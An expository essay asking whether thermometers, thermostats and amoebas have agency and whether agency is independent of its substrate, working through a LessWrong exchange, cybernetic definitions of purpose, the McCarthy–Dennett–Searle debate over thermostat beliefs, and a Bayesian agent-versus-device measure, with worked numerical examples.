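# Whether a thermometer has agency, and whether agency can be studied apart from what implements it

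## The question and the words it uses

Agency is the capacity of a system to steer outcomes toward a goal, and an agent is a system with this capacity. People are the standard example. Philosophers, biologists, control engineers and computer scientists all use the term, but they disagree about which systems have agency. Few would deny it to a dog, more would deny it to a single cell, and only some accounts extend it to a household device. They also disagree about whether agency is the same thing in flesh, silicon and metal, or depends so closely on what implements it that little can be said about it in general.

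### The exchange of January 2022

Both disagreements came up in a short exchange on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. On 6 January 2022, a contributor claimed that nobody can understand human agency without understanding the agency of an amoeba, a single-celled organism. The contributor argued that the two differ only in degree, and that anyone who disagrees must believe, openly or not, that humans are the only real agents, which is close to believing that only humans have souls. Most research on agency seemed to be about humans, so the contributor asked why it shouldn't begin with simple creatures, or even with agents that are not alive. The contributor granted that humans have an inside view of their own minds, but doubted that it helps much, because it comes with feelings of free will and conscious experience that were never under evolutionary pressure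 to be accurate.

This leaves out the possibility, raised by one commenter, that agency might appear only above some threshold of complexity, with amoebas below it. Without a threshold, the commenter asked, why stop at amoebas and not discuss the agency of electrons? Somebody who believes in such a threshold need not think humans are the only agents, since dogs and crows may well be above it. Another commenter, untroubled by the electron example, replied that if there is a threshold, or a blurry zone, that is where one would want to start.

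Another commenter agreed with the post and gave the example of a thermostat, a device that compares the measured temperature with a set point (the temperature it has to hold) and switches a heater or cooler accordingly. The commenter wrote that a thermostat is an agent under most natural notions of agency, because it changes the world in response to its inputs. In the commenter's view, people dislike this conclusion because they understand the mechanism, and they reserve the phrase "real agency" for things too complicated to follow.

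A commenter asked why, if it makes sense to begin with something simple, one shouldn't begin with something people already understand, such as a thermometer. Could anyone study the "real" agency of a thermometer, and what would that research programme look like? The commenter guessed that one could, but that it would not help with amoebas, because there isn't much to study in "abstract" agency apart from the substrate that implements it. For the same reason, the commenter would not study amoebas to understand humans, since the two are built too differently. The reply was that the point at issue was whether agency is substrate-independent and, if it is, whether one makes more progress by picking a particular substrate, working abstractly, or doing both.

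A thermometer's state tracks the temperature, but the device does nothing to regulate it, so the reason for calling the thermostat an agent does not apply to the thermometer. Someone could accept everything in the thermostat comment and still find the thermometer question odd.

### Three questions in one

The thermometer challenge mixes three separate questions: whether a thermometer has agency, whether agency can be separated from what implements it, and whether studying simple systems helps with complex ones.

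Whether a thermometer or a thermostat has agency depends first on whether agency belongs to the system at all. The thermostat comment described *real* agency as what people see in things they don't understand. *Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, an older LessWrong post that one participant in the exchange had written and linked to, states this idea more fully. It proposes that agency, in many cases, is a manifestation of the observer's inability to explain and predict. The user of a misbehaving program senses a hostile mind where its programmer sees a bug, and characters in a video game look less like agents the better a player can predict them. The effect comes from failing to make any useful prediction, as when somebody runs from a tornado and keeps misjudging where it will turn. Randomness alone does not produce it, because knowing that a thing behaves randomly is already a prediction about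 it. In the comments, the post's writer went further and denied any absolute difference between true and apparent agency.

If that is right, a thermometer has no agency for anyone who knows that mercury expands when it warms, and there is no "real" agency for a research programme to study. But the proposal explains the feeling of being up against an agent better than it explains agency. One commenter had written a simulated robot that hunts virtual food particles, knew exactly how it worked, and was still willing to grant it a limited agency of the same sort as a human's. That view seems better, because a system that steers outcomes toward a goal does not get worse at it when somebody learns how it works.

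The other way to take some heat out of the question is to stop expecting a yes or a no. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a profile over seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- representing the environment, the system's own state and the behaviours open to it
- having goals and directing resources at them
- assigning expected values to the available behaviours
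- selecting and starting behaviour on that basis
- planning sequences of actions and monitoring their progress
- learning from the gap between what the system expected and what happened
- doing all this more or less without outside control

Chai and Railton put systems that merely start one of a fixed set of responses to a stimulus, such as a nerve cell or a motion-sensitive light switch, at the bottom, and say they have little agency. A sponge larva comes a little higher. It has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims toward light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor itself. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and checks the floor for dust has a similarly low profile. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either the larva or the vacuum cleaner some claim to being an agent, and they contrast both with a grain of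 sand tossed about by a current, even when its path looks the same. On this scheme, a thermostat would sit near the light switch, and its set point would be something like a goal. A thermometer would score on representation, if on anything.

A system's substrate is the material and physical processes that implement it, such as mercury in glass, silicon, or living cells. Multiple realisation is the implementation of one kind of organisation in physically different ways. For example, one thermostat senses temperature with a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, and another uses an electronic sensor and a chip, but both compare a reading with a set point and switch a heater. Substrate independence is the stronger claim that systems made of different materials have the *same* agency if they share the right organisation. Two or three working examples establish multiple realisation, but they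 do not show that any material will do, or that changing the material leaves agency intact. A person can agree that cells and circuits both pursue goals and still hold that the circuit lacks something, for instance because it does not produce and repair its own parts.

Even if agency is substrate-independent, there may be little to learn about it in the abstract, and here the commenter with the thermometer had a better point than the phrasing suggests. A clock can run on a pendulum, a quartz crystal or dripping water, but the general theory of clocks amounts to little more than counting something regular, and most of what a clockmaker knows is about pendulums or quartz. Addition has also been done in many ways, from clay tokens to circuits, yet arithmetic is a rich theory that mentions neither. We can't tell from substrate independence alone whether agency is more like timekeeping or addition.

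*We are confused about agency*, a LessWrong essay that mostly rejects the slogan in its title, gives one argument that agency is more like clocks. It compares agency with life. Living things share some principles, such as Darwinian evolution, and some features, such as genes written in DNA, and thermodynamics limits all of them, but they use a great variety of mechanisms. The writer thinks agency is similar, and sees no prior reason to expect one elegant theory of *bounded* agents, which have limited time and computing power. A critic objected that a comprehensive theory of bounded agents should turn into the theory of unbounded ones as the limits are removed. The writer answered that this describes what a clean theory would have to do if there were one, and gives no reason to think there is one. A stronger objection was that a biologist who had placed every species in the Linnaean classification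 might have thought the conceptual work was finished, even though Darwin's theory was still to come. The present lack of a general theory is weak evidence that there will never be one, and the analogy with life arguably helps the critic as much as the essay, since a few general principles turned out to explain a great deal about living things.

Whether simple systems teach us anything about complex ones is a separate question. A system can be useful to study because it is *not* an agent. Another participant in the 2022 discussion remarked that anyone who could identify what keeps an amoeba from being an intelligent agent would have learned one thing that makes humans intelligent agents. Conversely, a thermostat might be an agent and still be useless for studying planning or regret, since it neither plans nor regrets.

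The commenter's own inference is also weaker than it seems. The commenter said that agency apart from its substrate offers little to study, and concluded "for the same reason" that amoebas won't help us understand humans. But amoebas and humans have largely the same substrate, since both consist of cells with membranes, proteins and DNA. They differ mostly in organisation. An amoeba is a single cell with no nervous system, while a human has trillions of cells and a large brain. If agency depended on living material, that would be a reason to study amoebas rather than thermometers. Amoebas and humans may still be too differently constructed for the comparison to help, but that objection is about organisation and needs its own argument.

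### A working definition

"Steering outcomes toward a goal" is a usable first definition of agency, but it is too loose to decide whether a particular system is an agent. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) argues that most definitions then available were also too unspecific to support a scientific programme, and that they tacitly assumed the features that make something an agent. The paper sets three conditions. An agent must define its own individuality, be the active source of activity in its environment (interactional asymmetry), and regulate that activity in relation to certain norms (normativity). A norm is whatever makes some outcomes count as success and others as failure. None of the conditions refers to a brain, and the paper finds that even minimal models of proto-cells, much simpler than an amoeba, can meet all three.

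A four-part version is more convenient for comparing devices with organisms. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is a source of its own actions, has a goal or norm, and adjusts its behaviour to suit that goal or norm. This version differs from the 2009 conditions in two ways. It splits normativity into two conditions, because a thing can be subject to a norm without adjusting its behaviour to it. It also requires only a boundary, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues require the system to draw that boundary itself. The second change makes it easier for machines to qualify as agents, and anyone who thinks the stricter wording is right will want to restore it.

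A thermometer is a poor candidate for agency. It has a boundary, the glass, but its mercury moves only as the surroundings warm or cool it, so it is hard to call the device a source of action. Its norm of accuracy belongs to the people who make and read thermometers, and a thermometer that reads two degrees too high does nothing to correct itself. A thermostat is a better candidate, because it switches the heater on and its next action depends on how far the room is from its set point. But a person chose the set point, so it is doubtful that the norm is the thermostat's own, and it isn't obvious whether its boundary includes only the box on the wall or the heater as well. An amoeba builds and repairs its own membrane, moves on energy that it has taken in itself, and changes course toward food, and what counts as success or failure for it does not depend on a person choosing a set point.

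These four parts deliberately leave out several capacities on Chai and Railton's list, including expectation, planning and learning, because requiring planning, for example, would exclude the amoeba by definition. The fourth part could also be stricter. *Discovering Agents* describes agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing what to do, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A device can respond to temperature without being able to change its rule.

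### Agency, consciousness and responsibility

Whether a thermostat has agency is a separate question from whether it is conscious, meaning whether there is anything it is like to be one. A system could in principle steer outcomes without feeling anything, and a person who is awake but paralysed feels a good deal while steering very little. Agency and consciousness are still close enough that researchers argue over which of them a given measurement captures. Desmond and Huneman (2022) propose that measures of information integration, which some theorists use to gauge consciousness, are more straightforwardly measures of agency. Their proposal makes sense only if the two differ, although they also regard them as "duals" in many respects.

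Moral responsibility requires more than the four parts. In a Trinity College Dublin thesis on how natural science might account for agency, Potter understands agency broadly as the ability to choose what one does, and to control it, for purposes, goals or reasons of one's own. He places this ability at the centre of moral and legal practice. An amoeba may have purposes in some thin sense, but it has no reasons that it could weigh or give. Calling an amoeba or a thermostat an agent is a claim about what it does, and does not imply that anyone should blame it when it goes wrong.

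## What a thermometer does, and what a thermostat adds

A liquid thermometer works by exchanging heat with whatever touches it. When someone puts a cold one into warm water, heat flows from the water through the glass into the mercury, at a rate roughly proportional to the difference in temperature. Mercury expands by about 0.018% per degree, much more than the glass, so the extra volume is forced up the narrow tube. If the bulb holds 0.2 cubic centimetres and the tube is 0.2 millimetres wide, the column rises by about a millimetre per degree. As the mercury warms, the temperature difference shrinks and heat flows more slowly. When the two temperatures are equal, the net flow stops and the column stands still.

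The temperature on the scale is then not quite the temperature that the water had before. The heat that warmed the thermometer came out of the water, so the water is now cooler. Suppose the thermometer has a heat capacity of 5 J/K, meaning that five joules warm it by one degree, and that it starts at 20 °C. Someone puts it into 100 grams of water at 80 °C. Each gram of water has a heat capacity of about 4.18 J/K, which makes 418 J/K in all. If no heat escapes, the final temperature is the average of the two starting temperatures, weighted by heat capacity:

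(418 × 80 + 5 × 20) / (418 + 5) ≈ 79.3 °C

Few people would care about the missing 0.7 of a degree. But for one gram of water, the same calculation gives a final temperature of (4.18 × 80 + 5 × 20) / (4.18 + 5), or about 47 °C. The water has cooled by 33 degrees and the thermometer has warmed by 27.

So a thermometer does change the world in a way that depends on its input. In water at 5 °C, the same thermometer would warm the water instead. The LessWrong commenter called a thermostat an agent because it changes the world in response to its inputs. Taken literally, that reason also applies to thermometers, teaspoons and stones. Requiring the change to be large doesn't help, because its size depends on the amount of water, and nobody thinks a thermometer becomes an agent when it is moved from a beaker to a thimble.

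The thermometer does not push toward any particular temperature. The two bodies settle at 79.3 °C in one case and 47 °C in the other, and if someone pours in more hot water, they will settle at a different temperature because nothing in the thermometer opposes the change. Defining an agent as anything that changes the world based on inputs therefore leaves out the goal, which is the part that matters.

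### Closing the loop

A thermostat contains something very like a thermometer. *The Things We Do*, a book about purposeful behaviour, uses a car's cruise control to distinguish the three parts of a feedback controller: a sensor, a comparator that compares the reading with a desired value, and an effector that acts on the difference. In a simple thermostat, the sensor is the two-metal strip, the comparator is an electrical contact whose position depends on the dial, and the effector is the heater. The heater warms the room, which changes the sensor's next reading and completes the feedback loop.

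In this example, a room's thermostat has a set point of 20 °C and switches the heater on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C. If the heater ran all the time, it could hold the room 30 °C above the outdoor temperature. Each hour, the room closes about a tenth of the gap between its current temperature and the one it would eventually reach.

When it is 5 °C outdoors, the room warms toward 35 °C with the heater on and cools toward 5 °C with it off. At 20 °C, the room is 15 degrees from both, so it warms as fast as it cools. The heater is on for about 40 minutes and then off for about 40, so it runs 50% of the time. When the outdoor temperature falls to 0 °C, the room warms toward 30 °C with the heater on and cools toward 0 °C with it off, so near 20 °C it warms by one degree an hour and cools by two. The heater is now on for 60 minutes and off for 30, so it runs about 67% of the time, and the room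 still stays within half a degree of 20 °C.

No part of the thermostat measures the outdoor temperature or works out the figure of 67%. The heater simply stays on longer because the room takes longer to climb back to the point where the contact opens. A timer that ran the same heater for half of every hour would do just as well at 5 °C outdoors and badly at any other temperature:

| Outdoors | Heater time with thermostat | Room with thermostat | Room with timer at 50% |
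|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 50% | about 20 °C | about 20 °C |
| 0 °C | 67% | about 20 °C | about 15 °C |
| −5 °C | 83% | about 20 °C | about 10 °C |
| −15 °C | 100% | about 15 °C | about 0 °C |

The last row shows the limit of the control. Below −10 °C the heater runs without a break and the room gets colder anyway.

The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry described this pattern in 1917, using a thermostat as an example. According to *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025), a dissertation on purpose in biology and cybernetics, Perry treated the environment's action as the independent variable, the response as the dependent variable, and the outcome as constant. In the worked example, these are the outdoor temperature, the heater time and the room temperature.

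If someone cuts the wire to the heater, the strip still bends as the room cools and the contact still closes at 19.5 °C, but the room cools to the outdoor temperature. The thermostat now only registers temperature, like a thermometer with a mark at 20 °C. Nothing inside its casing has changed, so the ability to regulate the room's temperature belonged to an arrangement that also included the wire, the heater and the room. This is a reason not to treat the box on the wall as the whole of the supposed agent.

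The loop controls the temperature of the sensor, which can differ from that of the room. If a lamp keeps the sensor four degrees warmer than the rest of the room, the thermostat will hold the sensor near 20 °C and the room near 16 °C. A householder who finds the room too cold is judging the thermostat by a variable it cannot control. Powers (1978) concluded more generally, in *Analysis of Purposive Systems*, that natural control systems can be organised only around the effects that their actions and outside events have on their own inputs, because those inputs contain every consequence that could matter to the system.

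### Direction of fit

A thermostat with a display may show 20 °C twice, once as the reading and once as the set point. If the room is at 17 °C, the reading is wrong, and somebody should recalibrate the sensor. The set point isn't wrong, because it is the temperature the room should be brought to. The reading and the set point differ in what philosophers call direction of fit, which is whether the number should match the room or the room should match the number.

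The usual illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if either list doesn't match what is in the basket, the detective has to correct his list, whereas the shopper has to correct the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's list in this respect, and desires and intentions are like the shopper's.

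Direction of fit depends on more than which of the two things changes. In the example of the single gram of water, the water's temperature changed more than the thermometer's, but nobody concludes that the water *ought* to have been at 20 °C, because the thermometer kept no fixed value for the water to depart from. The thermostat keeps its set point at 20 °C while the room's temperature varies, and the loop reduces the difference by changing the room's temperature. The thermostat's mechanism thus has a part that corresponds to each direction of fit.

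A thermometer only has a reading, so philosophers have used it as a model of knowledge rather than of action. In *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), David Armstrong compared it with non-inferential knowledge, which a person doesn't work out from other beliefs, such as knowing that it is raining by looking out of the window. An incorrect reading is like a false belief, and a correct reading from a bad thermometer is like a true belief that falls short of knowledge. A good thermometer's reading is like knowledge because a law of nature guarantees that it matches the temperature. For Armstrong, someone can therefore know a thing without being able to give reasons for it, if the right kind of law connects the belief with the fact. He did not conclude that thermometers know the temperature, since knowledge requires belief and a thermometer has none. He adopted Frank Ramsey's comparison of a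 belief to a map by which one steers, and a thermometer doesn't use its reading to steer.

Fred Dretske's account, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), begins with indication. One state indicates another condition if, in the circumstances, it would not occur unless the condition held. The height of a mercury column indicates temperature as tree rings indicate a tree's age, whether or not anyone looks. What a state indicates depends on the circumstances. A reading of 47 °C in the single gram of water indicates how warm the water is now. It also indicates that the water began at 80 °C, but only if the amount of water and the thermometer's starting temperature are fixed.

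Indication in this sense cannot be false, because a column that would have stood at 47 °C whatever the water's temperature indicates nothing about the water. Dretske therefore held that a state *represents* something only if it has the function of indicating that thing, since something with a function can fail to perform it. A thermometer's function comes from the people who make and use it, so on his view it has no representations of its own.

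The thermostat is a harder case for Dretske because its metal strip both indicates the temperature and switches the heater. He answers that the strip switches the heater because a designer knew what it indicates and wired it to the heater for that reason. In an animal that learns, the animal's own experience leads an internal state to cause a movement because of what the state indicates. Dretske thus requires more for belief than Ramsey's phrase suggests. The thermostat steers by its reading in a plain sense, but the reading is not a belief because the thermostat lacks this history of learning.

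### Purpose as negative feedback

Norbert Wiener and his colleagues became interested in the same devices through engineering. Wiener, a mathematician, and the engineer Julian Bigelow spent part of the Second World War trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project failed but led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of systems that reduce the gap between the present state and a goal. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth turned this idea into a definition.

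In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed classifying the behaviour of any object by its inputs and outputs, ignoring its internal structure. They call behaviour *active* if the object supplies the energy for its output, and *passive* otherwise, like that of a thrown stone. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event.

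Not every machine is purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to behave randomly. A clock moves in an orderly way but not toward a final condition. A gun can be used for a purpose or fired in all directions. A torpedo that seeks its target, however, is purposeful in itself.

In negative feedback, an object's distance from its goal controls its behaviour so as to reduce that distance. Rosenblueth and colleagues called purposeful behaviour controlled in this way "teleological", an old philosophical word for explanation by ends. They were less clear about whether purpose always needs negative feedback. They wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it, but they also classed a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful behaviour without feedback, because the strike is too fast for any signal from the frog to correct it. Nahas suggests that a signal from the goal starts the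 strike but does not guide it. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore strictly equate negative feedback only with teleological behaviour.

By these definitions a thermostat, together with its heater, is active, purposeful and teleological, but non-predictive, because it responds only to the present temperature. Rosenblueth and colleagues put the amoeba in the same class because it follows a source without extrapolating the source's path, whereas a cat runs to where the mouse is about to be. A thermometer does not meet the first condition, being active, because its behaviour is passive.

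The comparison also suggested a hypothesis about the brain. A feedback machine with too little damping overshoots its target, corrects too far the other way, and swings more and more widely until it misses altogether. Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any patients did the same, and Rosenblueth knew of a tremor that often follows injury to the cerebellum. A patient with this tremor looks normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water toward his mouth, his hand swings further and further until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The tremor is good evidence that some purposeful movement depends on feedback, but it is no evidence that feedback is enough for purpose.

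The American philosopher Richard Taylor thought it was not. *Philosophy of Science* printed his criticism, a reply and his rejoinder in a single issue in 1950. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), Taylor pointed out that if behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, then a still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but a small change to the definition would fix the problem.

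Taylor's objections about goals are more fundamental. People have searched for the Holy Grail, and if it doesn't exist, it can't send them signals or be correlated with them. He argued that even a torpedo's goal is the destruction of the ship rather than the ship itself, and the destruction hasn't happened yet. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate device without implicitly relying on human purposes. He held that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help bring it about.

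The objection about absent goals is partly right, as the thermostat shows. When the room is at 12 °C and the dial is set to 20 °C, the sensor's signal comes from the actual room, since there is no room at 20 °C to send one. It is therefore misleading to speak of signals *from the goal*, as Rosenblueth and colleagues did, but their other phrase, the margin of error, describes the device exactly. Their critic can object that this puts the goal inside the device, which a method restricted to inputs and outputs isn't supposed to examine. But an observer can find a thermostat's goal from outside by opening a window, lighting a fire, and noting the temperature to which the room keeps returning. This procedure would be much harder to apply to people looking for the Grail, since they have never found it.

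In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections to the original paper. They held that purpose must be recognisable from the act, not from speculation about what the acting object is like inside. Their example was a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a human driver or a set of mechanical sensors and controls is steering. It makes no difference to the danger the man faces, but it would matter greatly to a court, because a driver may want the man dead, while the controls carry out the plan of whoever installed them. The example supports using feedback to predict behaviour much better than it supports using feedback to determine whose purpose the behaviour has.

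According to Nahas, Rosenblueth and Wiener also revised their scheme in the reply to allow purposeful behaviour that is passive, such as the movement of a compass needle. But if a needle has a purpose because it swings back to north after a push, it is hard to see why a thermometer has none. If someone warms the bulb with a finger and lets go, the column returns to the temperature of the room, at a rate that depends on the remaining difference, as in a feedback controller. Rosenblueth and Wiener would have done better to keep the energy requirement of 1943, or to require that a device hold some variable at a value it would not otherwise have. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 °C on a freezing day meets the second condition, but a thermometer does not, because it only takes on the temperature of the room around it.

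This still leaves the question of whose goal the thermostat pursues. Perry was interested in thermostats but doubted that compensation amounts to purpose. The heater's response offsets the cold, but he saw no meaning in adding that it happens *in order to* offset the cold. He reserved purpose for animals that learn, which try one means after another towards a fixed end that determines what counts as success. A thermostat has only one means. The philosopher Hans Jonas objected that the cybernetic account confuses serving a purpose with carrying one out. Nahas agrees, and argues that a definition based on behaviour alone cannot distinguish a goal that belongs to the system from one that a maker or user has given it.

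That is a sound criticism of the 1943 definition, but it does not show that a thermostat fails to steer. Jonas himself allowed that feedback can describe a pilot who is only following orders, although it does not explain the commander's purpose. Such a pilot still steers the ship, even if the commander is asleep. Likewise, someone who sets the thermostat to 20 °C and leaves for the weekend has supplied the goal, but the feedback loop keeps the room at that temperature when the weather changes.

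## Agency as a useful description of a system

Several philosophers and computer scientists hold that a system is an agent if it is useful to describe it as one, and that there is no further fact about whether it is an agent. Asking whose goal a thermostat pursues assumes that the goal belongs to someone or something in particular, an assumption they have dropped.

### Three beliefs for a thermostat

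In an early version of the view, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that it is legitimate to say a machine believes something when the statement gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. His simplest case was a thermostat that turns the heat on a degree below its setting and off a degree above it. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribed no beliefs to it about the weather, its own beliefs or even whether the heat is on.

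McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he was partly trying to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. But he pointed out that the ascribed beliefs are the same for thermostats that measure temperature in quite different ways, so they describe an organisation that can be implemented in different materials.

Describing a thermostat as having beliefs can also help with repairs. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but a valve had stuck. Asking about beliefs let him distinguish a wrong reading from a correct reading followed by a failed action, although a heating engineer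 could have made the same distinction with the terms "sensor fault" and "valve fault".

To stop people from ascribing beliefs to everything, McCarthy proposed judging an assignment of beliefs to a machine's states as a whole. A good assignment is consistent, changes sensibly as new observations come in, and makes the machine's behaviour look like a reasonable way to pursue its goals. It also contains no more beliefs than it needs to meet these conditions, so a stone that never changes and does nothing is assigned none. A car is more complex than a thermostat, yet it is hard to say what a car believes or wants, so complexity is not the test. A thermometer would also do badly, because it does nothing that a belief such as "it is 20 °C" would help to explain.

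McCarthy compared the search for a good assignment to breaking a cipher. A codebreaker can't prove that a solution is the only one, but a second, different solution almost never turns up unless the message is very short. A thermostat's behavior is so simple that it resembles a very short message, so more than one assignment may fit it.

### What the belief is about

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the same example to ask what a thermostat's belief could be about. His *True Believers* (1981) distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the *physical stance*, one works from its materials and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, one assumes that it will do what its design requires, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing whether it contains gears or chips. From the *intentional stance*, one treats it as a rational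 agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. The same event in a thermostat can be described from each stance in turn: the metals bend by different amounts, the contact closes at 19.5 °C, or the thermostat turns on the boiler because it believes that the room is too cold.

Dennett claimed that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the full sense. He saw that this might include too much, such as the lectern in front of him, which could be described as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. That description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but he excluded it because everybody already knew that it would not move, and the beliefs had been made up to fit. A thermometer that "wants"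 to show the right temperature is a slightly better candidate, since the height of its column varies. But anyone who predicts the height this way relies on knowing that it is a thermometer, which is the design stance.

The thermostat passes this test, but its beliefs have very little content. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism would regulate the water in a tank if someone connected it to a float and a pump, or the speed of a train if someone connected it to a speedometer and a throttle. Apart from these connections, its internal state means at most something like "the A is too F", with A and F unspecified. The state is about a particular boiler only because someone has connected the mechanism to it.

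Dennett then imagined giving the device an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold. It would also choose the fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition gives the device's internal states more causes and effects, which leaves fewer other jobs it could do. A device that recognises shivering and buys heating oil would be poorly suited to running a train. Eventually only one interpretation works in practice, although others always remain possible in principle. At that point, Dennett says, the device has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is heating.

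This explains how a state could gradually come to be about something, with no single point at which representation begins. Dennett thought the difference between a thermostat and a person is one of degree, but so large that understanding the inside of a simple system gives very little basis for understanding the inside of a complex one. On his account, both sides of the LessWrong exchange could be right. The contributor who began with amoebas took a difference of degree as a reason to start with simple systems, while the commenter who brought up the thermometer doubted that this would help.

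### Are the beliefs only ours to ascribe?

The philosopher John Searle thought that any theory with this result refuted itself, because the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he asked what it would take for a piece of metal on the wall to have real beliefs, with content and a direction of fit, which could be strong or weak, anxious or secure. People do say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, but he thought they say this because they extend their own purposes to their tools. He objected that if having a mind depended on how somebody chose to describe a system, an observer could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as minds. His own view, stated in the paper's abstract, was that thinking requires internal causal powers equivalent to a brain's. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints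 his humorous story of asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed and getting the three beliefs in reply.

The appeal to plain fact won't persuade anyone who thinks that belief comes in very minimal forms, because that is the point in dispute. The hurricane argument is better. The philosopher Robert Nozick had put a similar one to Dennett. He asked whether people would have no beliefs from the point of view of Martians who could predict them particle by particle, as an engineer predicts a thermostat.

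Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something real. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move when he orders 500 shares, but they would not see that countless other movements, by him or anyone else, would have had the same effect on the market. In another of his examples, a woman's husband telephones to say he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to buy wine on the way. A human eavesdropper can predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. A Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, so the human's success would look like magic to him. People can therefore choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective matter.

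Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) says that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has found it. For example, a minute-by-minute log of whether a heater is on has 10,080 entries for one week. Given the temperature record, the rule "on at 19.5 °C, off at 20.5 °C" replaces nearly all of them, even if nobody ever thinks of it. Describing a hurricane as a mind is no shorter than describing it with meteorology, so the choice of description is not simply up to the observer.

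This is a good reply about people and hurricanes, but it doesn't show that the thermostat has beliefs. The pattern in the heater log is real, but the switching rule captures it without mentioning belief. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* describes a condition that the thermostat doesn't meet. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and it is not credible that a single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours and no others. We can unite these behaviours by saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. By that standard, we don't need to attribute beliefs to a thermostat, because one bending strip explains everything it does. The standard also depends less on ignorance than Dennett's appeal to practical prediction does, since a Martian could check whether the food-seeking behaviours have a common mechanism.

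### Devices and agents

If the issue is which description does better, we should be able to measure that, and *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor and Legg, 2018) gives a method. It treats a system as a box that receives an input and returns an output at each step. A *device* description is a rule that computes the next output directly from the inputs and outputs so far. An *agent* description consists of a goal and the prediction that the system will produce the outputs that would best achieve it.

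An observer who doesn't know which rule or which goal applies can average over many of each. This gives two mixtures, weighted averages of the probabilities that the individual descriptions assign to the observed behaviour:

M_device = Σ (weight of rule) × (probability of the behaviour under that rule)

M_agent = Σ (weight of goal) × (probability of the behaviour under that goal)

If the observer starts out thinking the two kinds of description equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

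P(agent, given the behaviour) = M_agent / (M_device + M_agent)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter could make the triangle follow any path, so the verdicts concern only its path, not any machinery inside it.

The device rules use only the triangle's last move and what is in front of it. Four possible last moves and six kinds of cell give 24 situations, so there are 4²⁴ fixed rules, or nearly 300 trillion. The mixture also includes unreliable rules. Under the mixture, if the triangle has been in a situation n times and made a certain move k of those times, the probability that it makes that move next time is (k + 1)/(n + 4). The first move in a situation therefore has a probability of 1/4, the same move a second time has 2/5, a third time 3/6, and so on. The probability of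 ten identical moves in one situation is the product of the first ten of these fractions, which is 1/286.

An agent's goal can only be one of the four balloons. The method works out the best moves toward each balloon from every square. It assumes that the agent makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, then averages over every value of ε from 0 to 1. Suppose the triangle makes ten moves, each the only best move toward the magenta balloon. The path's average probability given that goal is 1/11. That goal has a weight of 1/4, so the agent mixture gives the path a probability of at least 1/44. The device mixture gives it at most 1/286, and less if the path takes the triangle through several situations. Ten such moves therefore make "agent" at least 87% likely.

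The paper reports its results as negative log likelihoods, which are minus the natural logarithm of each mixture's probability. A lower figure means a better description, and a difference of one means the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
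| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the straight path, the agent description scores 6.85 higher than the device description on a natural log scale, which makes it about 940 times as likely. The agent description is also more likely for the roundabout route, which took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, because the blue balloon is hard to reach without aiming for it. For circling, the device description is nearly 300 million times as likely as the agent description.

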